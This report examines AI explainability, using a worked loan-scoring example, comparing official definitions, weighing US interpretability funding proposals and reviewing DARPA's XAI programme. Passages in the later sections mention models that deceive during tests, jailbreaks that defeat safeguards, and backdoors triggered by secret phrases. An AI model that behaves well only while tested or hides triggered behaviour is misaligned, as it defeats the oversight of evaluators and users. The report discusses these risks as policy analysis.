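# Public-private initiatives for AI explainability: what they have tried and what explanation standards require

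## What does it mean to explain an AI decision?

Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for an AI system's outputs in terms that a given person can understand and use. Modern systems are hard to explain because developers fit a model to data, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match past examples well enough, rather than writing out the rules for a decision. Afterwards, even the developers may be unable to say why the model turned down one loan applicant and accepted another. The large language models behind chatbots pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Governments, companies and universities have worked together on explainability for about a decade, and some laws and technical standards now call for explanations.

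Interpretability, transparency and human oversight are related but distinct. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works inside, and also the research field that studies this. Transparency is broader and means that the people concerned can get information about a system, including its purpose, its training data, its known limits and the fact that it is being used. Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, question and correct or stop a system's decisions. A lender can be open about using a scoring model and still be unable to explain a refusal, or it can explain the refusal to an applicant who has nobody to appeal to.

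### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and accepts anyone who reaches 400:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands − 60 × missed payments + 5 × years in the job

An applicant has an income of 40, two missed payments and three years in the job. The score is 300 + 160 − 120 + 15 = 355, and the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 50, half a missed payment and five years in the job, scores 495. Of the 140-point difference, 90 points come from missed payments, 40 from income and 10 from years in the job.

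| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference | Points per unit | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −10 | +4 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −60 | −90 |
| Years in the job | 3 | 5 | −2 | +5 | −10 |
| Total | | | | | −140 |

The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. The shares depend on who the applicant is compared with. If that person has the same income of 40, no missed payments and five years in the job, and scores 485, income's share drops to zero and the share for missed payments grows to −120. Both tables would be correct, but they explain the score using different comparisons, and a lender who reports one of them has chosen which comparison to use.

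A counterfactual explanation instead names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 415 and got the loan. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, suggests that this form may suit lay people better than a technical account. The paper describes a counterfactual as the smallest change that would flip the result, but there is no common measure for comparing a change in missed payments with a change in income. Either an income of 51.25 or twelve years in the job would also have brought the score to 400. A counterfactual is not always usable as advice, since nobody can go back and make a missed payment on time.

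### Why the split is exact here

The three shares add up to exactly −140 because the formula only adds weighted inputs. Each input has one fixed weight, so a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points whatever the applicant earns. Each share is the weight times the input's difference from the average.

A small change to the formula spoils this. Suppose each missed payment subtracts 60 points for applicants with an income of 45 or more, and 90 points for everyone below that. The refused applicant now scores 295, which is 200 points below average. Job tenure still accounts for 10 of those points, but income no longer has a definite share. Starting from the average applicant, lowering the income first takes off 55 points (40 for the income itself and 15 because the average applicant's half a missed payment now counts for more), and the additional missed payments then take off 135. Adding the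 missed payments first takes off 90, and lowering the income then takes off 100. With the 10 points for tenure, both orders total 200, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, adopts the reasonable convention of averaging over all such orders.

A neural network consists largely of dependencies like this one. It passes inputs such as income and missed payments through layers of intermediate values. After the first layer, each weight multiplies a value that already mixes the inputs, and between layers a non-linear function bends the result or cuts it off, so no single number in the network is the weight on missed payments. An engineer can calculate exactly how the score would respond to a tiny change in one input, but the answer may not hold for a change as large as one missed payment, or for the next applicant.

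The network would be hard to explain even if nothing about it were secret. Anyone with access to it could print out its weights and have the complete formula, just as with the lender's score. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the printout would contain 175 billion numbers. ISO/IEC, the joint committee of the two main international standards bodies, addressed this problem in the final draft of a technical specification on explainability, dated March 2025. Under the draft's definition, a model is inherently interpretable only if it holds its decision process in an intelligible form, and millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible.

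Language models also lack the short list of named inputs that makes a loan score easy to discuss. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts them with WordNet, a 1995 database in which people entered by hand that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms. Anyone can look up why WordNet relates two words. A language model learns its associations from trillions of words of text and stores them on top of one another, and ARI argues that this entanglement also produces the model's capability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a random draw picks each next word from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and part of the true reason for a particular wording may be the draw.

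### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The lender's score is an inherently interpretable model because its weights are the explanation. Short decision trees are also inherently interpretable, as are generalised additive models, which use a separate curve for each input and add up the results. A model's size matters as much as its form. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once. By that estimate, a reader could follow any single path through a tree with four hundred branches but could hardly take in the whole tree, which is one reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

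When nobody can read the model, the alternative is a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One such method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of one application, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. This formula describes only how the model treats applications similar to the original, though it may look much like the lender's formula, and the model itself remains unreadable.

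LIME produces a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. For the lender's score, the same three weights serve both purposes, which is unusual, but a careless reader can still draw the wrong general rule from one decision. Missed payments contributed most to this applicant's refusal, but the lender does not refuse everyone with two missed payments. Someone with two missed payments, an income of 50 and five years in the job scores 405 and gets the loan.

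That false rule is also an example of an explanation that is convincing but not faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, which doesn't depend on how good the explanation sounds. Suppose the refusal letter cites the applicant's existing debts. Debt is a sensible ground for refusing credit, and the applicant might well accept it, but the formula contains no debt term. The flaw in a letter that cites short job tenure would be harder to spot, because tenure is an input and did lower the score. But with the average five years in the job, the applicant would have scored 365 and still failed.

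ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. The draft defines an explanation as either of the two, put in a form that people can understand. The letter about debts could therefore count as an explanation if the debts were large enough to warrant a refusal. This seems too generous for a definition that regulated firms may rely on, because an applicant who pays off the debts and applies again will get the same score of 355.

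With the lender's formula, anyone can test an explanation by changing the input it names and recalculating. The same test is less conclusive for a complex model, since the result can depend on the other inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A language model's written explanation of its own answer needs the same scrutiny, because the model generates that explanation too.

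### The same words in official documents

Official bodies disagree about terminology, and in one case they give the two main terms opposite meanings. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, explainability refers to "how" the system made a decision and interpretability to "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reverse these definitions and acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, agrees with them in the explanatory report to its 2024 convention on AI. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the published version of the specification, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term.

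| Source | Word for an account of the mechanism (the formula and weights) | Word for the reasons behind an output (missed payments, income) | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Explainability | Interpretability | A separate characteristic: "what happened" |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability | A precondition for supervisors to assess a model |
| Council of Europe | Interpretability | Explainability | The wider principle, with both as aspects of it |
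| ISO/IEC | Explainability | Explainability | Communicating appropriate information about the system (wording of the ISO/IEC draft) |

Accounts of explainability can differ even within a single page. *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022), from ITI, a trade association of technology companies, first presents explainability as the answer to "why" and a few lines later as "focused more on the how". NIST had hoped to sort out what its *AI Research* (2020) describes as a "complex entanglement of terminology and taxonomy", and in 2021 it published four principles of explainable AI.

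Definitions of explainability also differ in whose understanding counts, which probably matters more in practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect the definitions that financial firms encounter. In 2021, US regulators defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, without mentioning any person. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, elsewhere asks that bank personnel reasonably understand the system. The OECD's principles concern the people affected by the outcome. A lender could satisfy the Comptroller's definition with a technical manual that would be useless to a loan applicant. ISO/IEC handles this best by tying explainability to "a given human audience", which requires anyone who calls a system explainable to specify to whom.

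### Who needs the explanation, and what for

The person affected wants to know whether the decision was right and what would change it. Our applicant needs the local explanation, which is that the application failed because of two missed payments and a modest income, and would have passed with one fewer missed payment. The applicant can then check the payment record and dispute an entry. The full list of weights would add little, and a global account of how the lender treats applicants would add even less.

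The operator, here a loan officer, must decide how much to rely on the score in a particular case. An attribution shows which factors to check. If most of the shortfall comes from missed payments, the officer can ask about them and may learn that one was the bank's error, in which case the corrected score is 415.

Developers use explanations to find faults. If one branch enters monthly income where the model expects yearly income, an applicant on 40 a year appears with 3.3, and the income line of the attribution shows about −187, an error any competent engineer would notice. ITI observes that many explanation tools in use are meant to help engineers fix bugs, not to explain outcomes to users. A tool's success with engineers may therefore be poor evidence of how well applicants fare.

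Auditors and regulators look at the whole model. They might ask whether giving five points per year in the job puts younger applicants at a disadvantage. Even a faithful explanation of a single refusal cannot answer that question. They need the lender's decisions across many applicants, along with the model's weights, or a global explanation if the weights are unreadable. They also want to know how the model behaves under unusual conditions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

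Oversight draws on all of this but requires more. The Council of Europe uses the word for the whole system of monitoring, including laws, audits, certification and supervisory authorities, and treats human oversight as one part of it. For the loan officer, human oversight requires time to question a score and the authority to overrule it, and an explanation provides neither. An explanation can even weaken oversight. ITI warns that it may create misplaced confidence in a system. Misplaced confidence leads to overreliance, which means people accept the system's output when it is wrong.

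Some guidance nonetheless offers human oversight as a remedy for missing explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors lists it among the measures insurers should consider when a system is too complex to explain to the desired level. This places a heavy burden on the reviewer. A loan officer who sees only "355, refuse" can check that the clerk typed the income correctly, but can do little else except accept the decision or guess whether it is right.

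## Why have people called for a national initiative on explainability?

A government agency that buys an AI system can end up with answers that nobody there can check. In the United States, advisory bodies, think tanks and the White House have all cited this problem as a reason for public spending on research. Until about 2024, they usually wrote about explainability in general, as one item on a long list. The 2025 proposals focus on interpretability, especially the inner workings of large language models.

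### What the proposals asked for

The 2019 federal AI research plan placed explainability under safety and security. Miliard described the aim as replacing black boxes with "explainable" systems (*Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity*). The plan also added a focus on public-private partnerships, which the Center for Data Innovation welcomed as a way to widen access to data, facilities and expertise (*Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*, 2019). The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (National Science and Technology Council, 2023) kept the 2019 strategies and added one on international collaboration.

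In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, that nobody would adopt, use or fund AI systems that routinely fail or behave unpredictably. It also recommended more federal money for interpretability research. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer published an AI policy roadmap that endorsed the commission's target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and listed explainability among the topics the money should cover.

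More specific requests came in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, answered a White House call for ideas by proposing a "grand challenge" in interpretability, comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. In June, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, published a memo on the subject, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. FAS asked the government to fund interpretability research, sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, and favour interpretable systems when buying AI. Under the agreements, government experts would attack AI systems to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and researchers would use interpretability tools to fix those weaknesses.

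In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) devoted a section to interpretability, control and robustness. It argues that technologists know broadly how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The plan set out three actions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a technology programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A forthcoming federal research plan was to prioritise these areas, and several agencies were to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. ARI's guide followed in August with requests similar to those of FAS.

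| Proposal | Money | Expertise and joint work | Disclosure | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, early 2025 | Prizes within a "grand challenge" | Defence and intelligence agencies specify what they need | No request | Promises to buy solutions that meet set criteria |
| FAS, June 2025 | Grants, prizes, tax credits | Research agreements with companies and research groups | Possibly helpful, but perhaps not enough to rank companies | Preference for interpretable systems |
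| White House, July 2025 | DARPA-led programme, with no sum named | Joint hackathon with universities | No request specific to interpretability | No preference for interpretability |
| ARI, August 2025 | Research funding through NSF, DARPA and CAISI | AI experts placed across agencies | A standard format, which CAISI would develop | Tax credits or a purchasing preference |

FAS proposed funding the work through the new research plan, which would name interpretability as a strategic priority. The White House budget office would tell agencies to align their budgets with the plan, agencies such as DARPA and the NSF would write their requests accordingly, and Congress would appropriate the money. These steps all depend on the research plan, which the Action Plan still described as forthcoming in July 2025. The public could comment on it from 29 April to 29 May 2025 (NITRD, *Comments received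 in Response To Request for Information*, 2025).

The research plan does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026), a review that runs to 27 August, names the administration's other main science and AI strategies but not this one. That is weak evidence, since the review also classes 33 of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as impossible to verify publicly. The White House released the similarly titled *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August, and *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (The Next Web) reported that a more detailed AI strategy would follow from it. That series concerns technology for national security and does not replace the research plan. Funding for the Action Plan's programme may also fall. *How will Trump's new science strategy change US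 research?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF by more than half.

### Do people refuse to use systems they cannot explain?

FAS bases much of its case on the commission's warning, but the commission was writing about unreliable systems, and FAS applies the warning to opaque ones. A system can have one of these problems without the other. Anyone can read the lender's formula, but it might still predict repayment very poorly, while a neural network might predict it very well and remain unreadable.

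The White House links the two by arguing that people cannot predict what they cannot explain. This argument is more convincing for unusual cases than for common ones. A tester can measure how often a model makes errors on ordinary satellite images without knowing anything about its internals, but that error rate is a poor guide to how the model will perform on an image unlike any in the test.

The warning has not held up well as a forecast about adoption. The Wilson Center describes purchasing schemes that now give federal agencies negotiated access to commercial AI systems, and a presidential memorandum that told agencies to speed up their access to advanced models. The government took these steps without waiting for an interpretability breakthrough. Opacity does keep AI out of some uses. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer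 Anthropic, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Without that legal duty, however, a lender might be quite willing to use an opaque model. The Action Plan, too, lists distrust or lack of understanding as only one cause of slow adoption in fields such as health care, alongside complicated regulation and missing risk standards.

A better argument starts from the opposite observation, that agencies will buy these systems anyway. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for ARI, Nonnecke calls unpredictability unacceptable where AI guides defence systems or supports intelligence work. The pace of purchasing makes this claim about what agencies should accept more urgent.

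### Who pays for knowledge that rivals can use?

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not diminish another's and nobody can easily stop others from using it. Published research has both properties. Suppose a method for finding hidden faults in language models would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five companies $20 million. Together the companies would save $100 million, but none would spend $50 million to save $20 million, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to publish. The country would be better off if the government paid the $50 million.

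IFP's argument is more about the direction of AI research than the total amount. It concedes that private firms around the world spend trillions of dollars on AI, but says they put less effort into interpretability, robustness and security than into commercial applications. It counts the Human Genome Project and DARPA's role in the early internet among its precedents. FAS adds that the federal research plan exists for risky work that industry is unlikely to take on because the returns may not come soon.

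One objection to a national initiative is that AI laboratories already fund this research. FAS itself credits the companies behind the most advanced models with recent milestones in interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, investing in start-ups in the field, and would try to use the results to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. He added that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest more themselves.

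If one company in the example can keep the method secret and win $60 million in contracts with it, that company will pay for the research and the other four will go without the method. The public would then lose more from secrecy than from research not being done, and the remedy would be grants that require publication. Tax credits for companies, which FAS also suggests, would do little about secrecy unless they carried the same requirement. Neither FAS nor ARI estimates how much the laboratories now spend or how much would be enough, so the argument supports some public role but doesn't establish how large it should be.

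### What outside researchers can see

To study a model's internals, researchers need the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, which a chat window doesn't show. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, so most outsiders work with open-weight models, which anyone may download, or with small models of their own. The White House acknowledged in the Action Plan that academic research often depends on access to weights and training data. It proposed to widen access to companies' computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for researchers.

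That facility has grown and, according to the Wilson Center, has supported more than 600 research teams, with contributions from 28 private organisations. This count does not measure how many of those teams could examine the inside of a leading closed model, which is the access in dispute.

Outside researchers' limited access to large models matters more if findings from small models don't carry over to large ones. Amodei thinks that academics can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources, and he encourages them to join. But he notes that larger models are more complicated, and critics of the field doubt that results from small models will scale. If the critics are right, a well-funded university team could still be studying the wrong models. Grants alone would not solve this problem, but research agreements of the kind FAS proposes would address it if they gave outsiders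 the large models' weights or a supervised way to work with them.

### Amodei's race

The most urgent argument for a national effort is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than our understanding of how the models work. Amodei calls it a race. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In April 2025, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had set itself the nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

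His optimism came from recent results. Anthropic's researchers had identified over 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by his estimate they had found about 3 per cent at most. In another experiment, one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and other teams tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the tools added to ordinary investigation.

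It is too early to judge the five-to-ten-year bet, but the 2027 goal is close, and at least one event in 2026 counts against an early success. Amodei had hoped that seeing inside the models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. According to the Wilson Center, the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system in June 2026, after the company's partners reported jailbreaks that undermined its controls. People involved in the discussions recalled that Anthropic's leaders had described the same system to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon". We can't tell from one case how far understanding lags behind capability, but it fits Amodei's worry that capability would advance first.

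The FAS memo relies too heavily on this forecast. It attributes Amodei's bet to "AI companies", saying they project that a reliable understanding of AI models could take five to ten years, and compares this with other people's expectation of human-level AI as early as 2027. The five-to-ten-year figure is one executive's judgement about a field in which his company has a stake, and he offered it as good news. The memo's argument also assumes that public money would speed up interpretability enough to matter.

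Amodei himself asked governments for something different. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing before release, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see who was behaving responsibly. He opposed any legal duty to perform the scans, because the practice is so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He also supported export controls on chips to China, hoping that a lead of one or two years would give democracies some time to work on interpretability.

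### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability, the research he was promoting, had failed and that its funders should reduce their funding. This research seeks the internal computations that cause a network's behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, in part, that an explanation short enough for a person to use can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary has to leave something out, and it will tend to omit the rare cases, where dangerous failures often occur. Hendrycks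 and Hiscott compare the model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following each molecule.

The two critics also point to a decade of results in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, and call the total return "roughly nonexistent". They recall that in 2020 researchers set layers of an image model to random values and found that one popular explanation method produced nearly the same pictures as before. In 2021 other researchers found a clear pattern in what activated a neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to a different dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did a single task, and the parts it identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Anthropic's 30 million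 features, after they did worse than a simple baseline on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Of the items on this list, the comparison with the baseline most weakens the case for public funding. An incomplete method can still be worth funding, but it is hard to justify spending public money on an expensive method that performs worse than a cheap one on a useful task, until it does better on other tasks. Amodei's essay does not address this point.

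The argument about size is less decisive. A paragraph can't explain the whole model, but a developer often wants to know about one fault, much as the refused applicant asked about one decision. A diagnosis such as "this model exploits a loophole in the task" fits on a page. Rare cases remain a problem because the developer must first know that there is something to diagnose. ARI accepts much of the criticism but argues that an indicator that is often right is still useful alongside other evidence. It gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S", which responded to "stream", "send" and "store" but frequently missed "short". ARI expects such gaps to persist.

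Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and tries to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. Hendrycks works on it himself, so like Amodei he has an interest in the comparison. ARI warns that these interventions are blunt, because a change that suppresses toxicity may also suppress justified confrontation. It would fund both approaches. If the critics are right, that would be a poor reason to have no national programme, though it would justify changing what the programme funds.

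Testing is the more serious competitor for funding. *Trust in AI* (2022) makes the strongest claim for it, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the model as a black box is both. Testing is also already producing results. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment of a third, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. Nonnecke compares such evaluations to drug approval, which supports the case for testing because regulators have approved drugs based on trials before anyone knew how the drugs worked.

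Amodei replies that the comparison fails for deception. A model that has learned to deceive may behave well during tests, and he likens a purely behavioural test to asking people whether they are terrorists. IFP raises a related worry about backdoors, which are hidden alterations that change a model's behaviour in ways its user did not intend. If a secret phrase triggers the backdoor, a tester who never types that phrase will miss it. These are real limits of testing, but they support interpretability only to the extent that its tools can find what the tests miss, which also has to be tested. Amodei's experiment with the deliberately faulty model was one such test.

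For ordinary errors, testing deserves public money more than interpretability does, because it measures the failures directly. The argument for interpretability is strongest for faults that a model could hide, or that appear only under conditions nobody thought to test. FAS agrees that evaluations and control measures must accompany interpretability, and the White House gave evaluations a separate heading in the Action Plan. The disagreement is mostly about how to divide the funding, and none of the parties has specified a total budget.

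### Buying the more interpretable model

A purchasing preference looks like the cheapest of the proposals, since the government is buying AI anyway. FAS suggests that agencies count not understanding how a system works internally as part of its cost. Suppose one vendor offers a language model for $10 million and another offers one for $12 million that it calls more interpretable. To choose the second on these grounds, the agency must establish that the model is more interpretable and value the difference at more than $2 million.

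A buyer of scoring models could often insist on a readable formula, like the lender's, where it predicts about as well as a neural network. Buyers of language models don't have that choice, because nobody can read any of the candidates. Counting the features that each vendor has identified would be a poor way for the agency to compare them, since 30 million labels may cover a small part of one model and a large part of another, and some labels will be as unreliable as the one for the letter S. Counting research papers would reward a vendor's laboratory but reveal little about the product on sale.

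FAS's preference requires a ranking, which FAS concedes is "currently challenging" to define. The memo sometimes describes a ranking of companies' efforts and sometimes a ranking of the systems themselves, although a company may try very hard and still sell a model that nobody understands. FAS presents the preference as an interim measure but expects the ranking to come out of the research that its other two recommendations would fund, so the preference would have to wait for those long-term measures. ARI's version, for models with "demonstrable" interpretability, does not specify what would count as a demonstration.

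Federal guidance from December 2025 requires language models bought by agencies to meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and advises agencies against forcing vendors to disclose model weights (Edwards, 2026, *White House AI Action Plan*). An agency that follows this advice will usually have to rely on the vendor's own account of how interpretable a closed model is, or on an outside assessor to whom the vendor grants access.

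IFP's plan to pay for solutions that meet set criteria needs measurement too, but the criteria can be narrower. An agency could hide a backdoor in a model and offer a prize to whoever finds it, with some teams using only black-box tests for comparison. This would show whether a tool can do one job that the government needs, and whether cheaper black-box tests do it as well. It would not produce a general score for interpretability. The lack of such a score is one of the gaps left for research programmes such as AI Forge, which began in June 2026.

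## What did DARPA's Explainable AI programme try and find?

DARPA ran its Explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. It paid universities and companies to build AI systems with explanations and to measure how the explanations affected users. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) date the idea to 2015 in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Two of them, David Gunning and Matt Turek, led the programme at different times.

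DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal of helping end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. End users were people who had to act on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts or operators of autonomous vehicles. The word "appropriately" matters because misplaced trust leads to overreliance. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a progress report, adds that users should learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future. By that standard, a loan officer who understood why a system refused one application would also need to be able to predict its decision on the next.

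### Money and teams

XAI received $11.1 million in fiscal year 2017, according to DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). The next year's edition, DARPA (2019), lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.05 million for 2020. If Congress granted the full request, XAI received about $73 million over those four years, not counting 2021. The $17.4 million for 2018 was a quarter of DARPA's spending that year on its whole project for AI and human-machine symbiosis.

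Eleven teams built systems. Universities led seven (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers). Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four, usually with university partners. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory, a government body, ran the evaluation under David Aha, who wrote the 2019 report with Gunning.

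DARPA used contracts and similar agreements instead of grants. In its call for proposals, it asked teams to deliver their source code and give the government at least the right to use it, and it strongly encouraged open-source terms. These requests guarded against secrecy, though less firmly than a duty to publish would.

### Analysts and operators

The teams worked on two kinds of problem. The first is data analytics, in which a model classifies events in large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which ones to report or investigate. Gunning and Aha give the example of footage that the model labels as two trucks loading. Such models raise many false alarms and become less reliable as the events they classify change, so the analyst needs reasons to keep or discard each label.

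In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, on a series of missions. The vehicle's decision rules come from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. After a mission, the operator reviews an explanation of what the vehicle did and decides which tasks to give it next. This is harder than the analyst's job in one respect, because the operator has to judge what the vehicle will do somewhere it has never been, while the analyst can often check a label against the footage.

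Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy, and five only on data analytics. Many of their first test problems had little to do with military work. They included Atari games, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about photographs, and cooking videos.

### Three ways to get an explanation

DARPA's first strategy, which it called deep explanation, was to change or add to a neural network so that it gives explanations along with its answers. Raytheon BBN did this for a system that answers questions about pictures. The company matched individual neurons in the network to things that people recognise, such as wheels and handlebars. When the network answers "bicycle", the system finds which labelled neurons were active and uses their labels to write an explanation, such as "the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It also highlights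 the parts of the picture that most affected those neurons, retrieves similar cases from the training data, and gives reasons for rejecting other answers.

That sentence is faithful only if the labels are right and the labelled neurons produced the answer. A neuron labelled "wheel" might respond to anything round, and the network might have relied mostly on the road under the bicycle. Such labels may also not hold on other data, since the pattern found in the BERT neuron disappeared on a different dataset.

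The second strategy was to use interpretable models from the start. The team at the University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to recognise activities in cooking videos. These models are tractable because a computer can calculate their probabilities in a reasonable time. Suppose such a model gives a 90 per cent probability of slicing when a knife and a cucumber are both in view, and 20 per cent when only the cucumber is. A user who asks why the model chose "slicing" can read the rule and see that the probability was high because a knife was in view. The Dallas interface also lets users correct the model or add background knowledge.

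The Dallas team combined these models with neural networks to make learning faster and more accurate, but this brings back part of the original problem. If a neural network detects the knife, the rules explain what the system infers from the knife but not why the network detected one.

Model induction, the third strategy, fits a simpler model to an existing one. LIME works this way, and DARPA cited the paper that introduced it. Charles River Analytics went further by running experiments on the internals of a network. A user names the concepts that matter in the field. The software identifies how the network represents each concept, then repeatedly includes or removes it and records how the output changes. It uses these results to build a causal model, which it presents to the user as a narrative. The company tried this on a network that detects pedestrians. If removing legs from the network's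 representation made it miss most pedestrians, the narrative would list legs as a main cause of detection.

Interventions of this kind are better evidence than a plausible story, but they cover only the concepts that somebody thought to name. If the network depends on shadows and nobody listed shadows, the causal model will omit them. In the same passage of the call, DARPA also suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning, which can easily produce explanations that are convincing but wrong.

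### Measuring an explanation with people

Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but they argue that researchers have to judge an explanation by how much it helps its users. In the IHMC team's model of this process, an explanation changes the user's mental model, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model may improve the user's performance on the task, and experience of the system should lead users to trust it when they have good reason to. The programme had a measure for each part of this process.

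| Measure | What researchers assess | What it would mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | It names the factors and the size of their effects |
| Satisfaction | The user's own rating of the explanation | The officer finds it clear and useful |
| Mental model | Whether the user can predict the system in new situations | The officer can predict the next applicant's result |
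| Task performance | Whether the user does the job better | The officer makes fewer bad lending decisions |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to follow the system | The officer accepts sound scores and overrules faulty ones |

An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. The refusal letter that cited the applicant's debts might score well on satisfaction, but a loan officer who believed it would wrongly predict a higher score for an applicant who had paid off the debts. A prediction test can therefore expose some unfaithful explanations that a satisfaction rating would miss, but not all of them, because an explanation can be wrong about the model and still help people predict the common cases well. None of the five measures, as Gunning and Aha describe them, directly compares the explanation with the model's computation.

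The experiments compared four groups of participants. Three used the new system, with full, partial or no explanations, and a control group used a leading system that could not give explanations. Suppose users make the right decision 70 per cent of the time with the control system, 66 per cent with the new system without explanations, and 74 per cent with full explanations. The explanations add eight percentage points, but without the control group, researchers could not tell that four of those points only make up for a weaker model. Comparing the partial and full explanations shows which parts of the full version were worth including.

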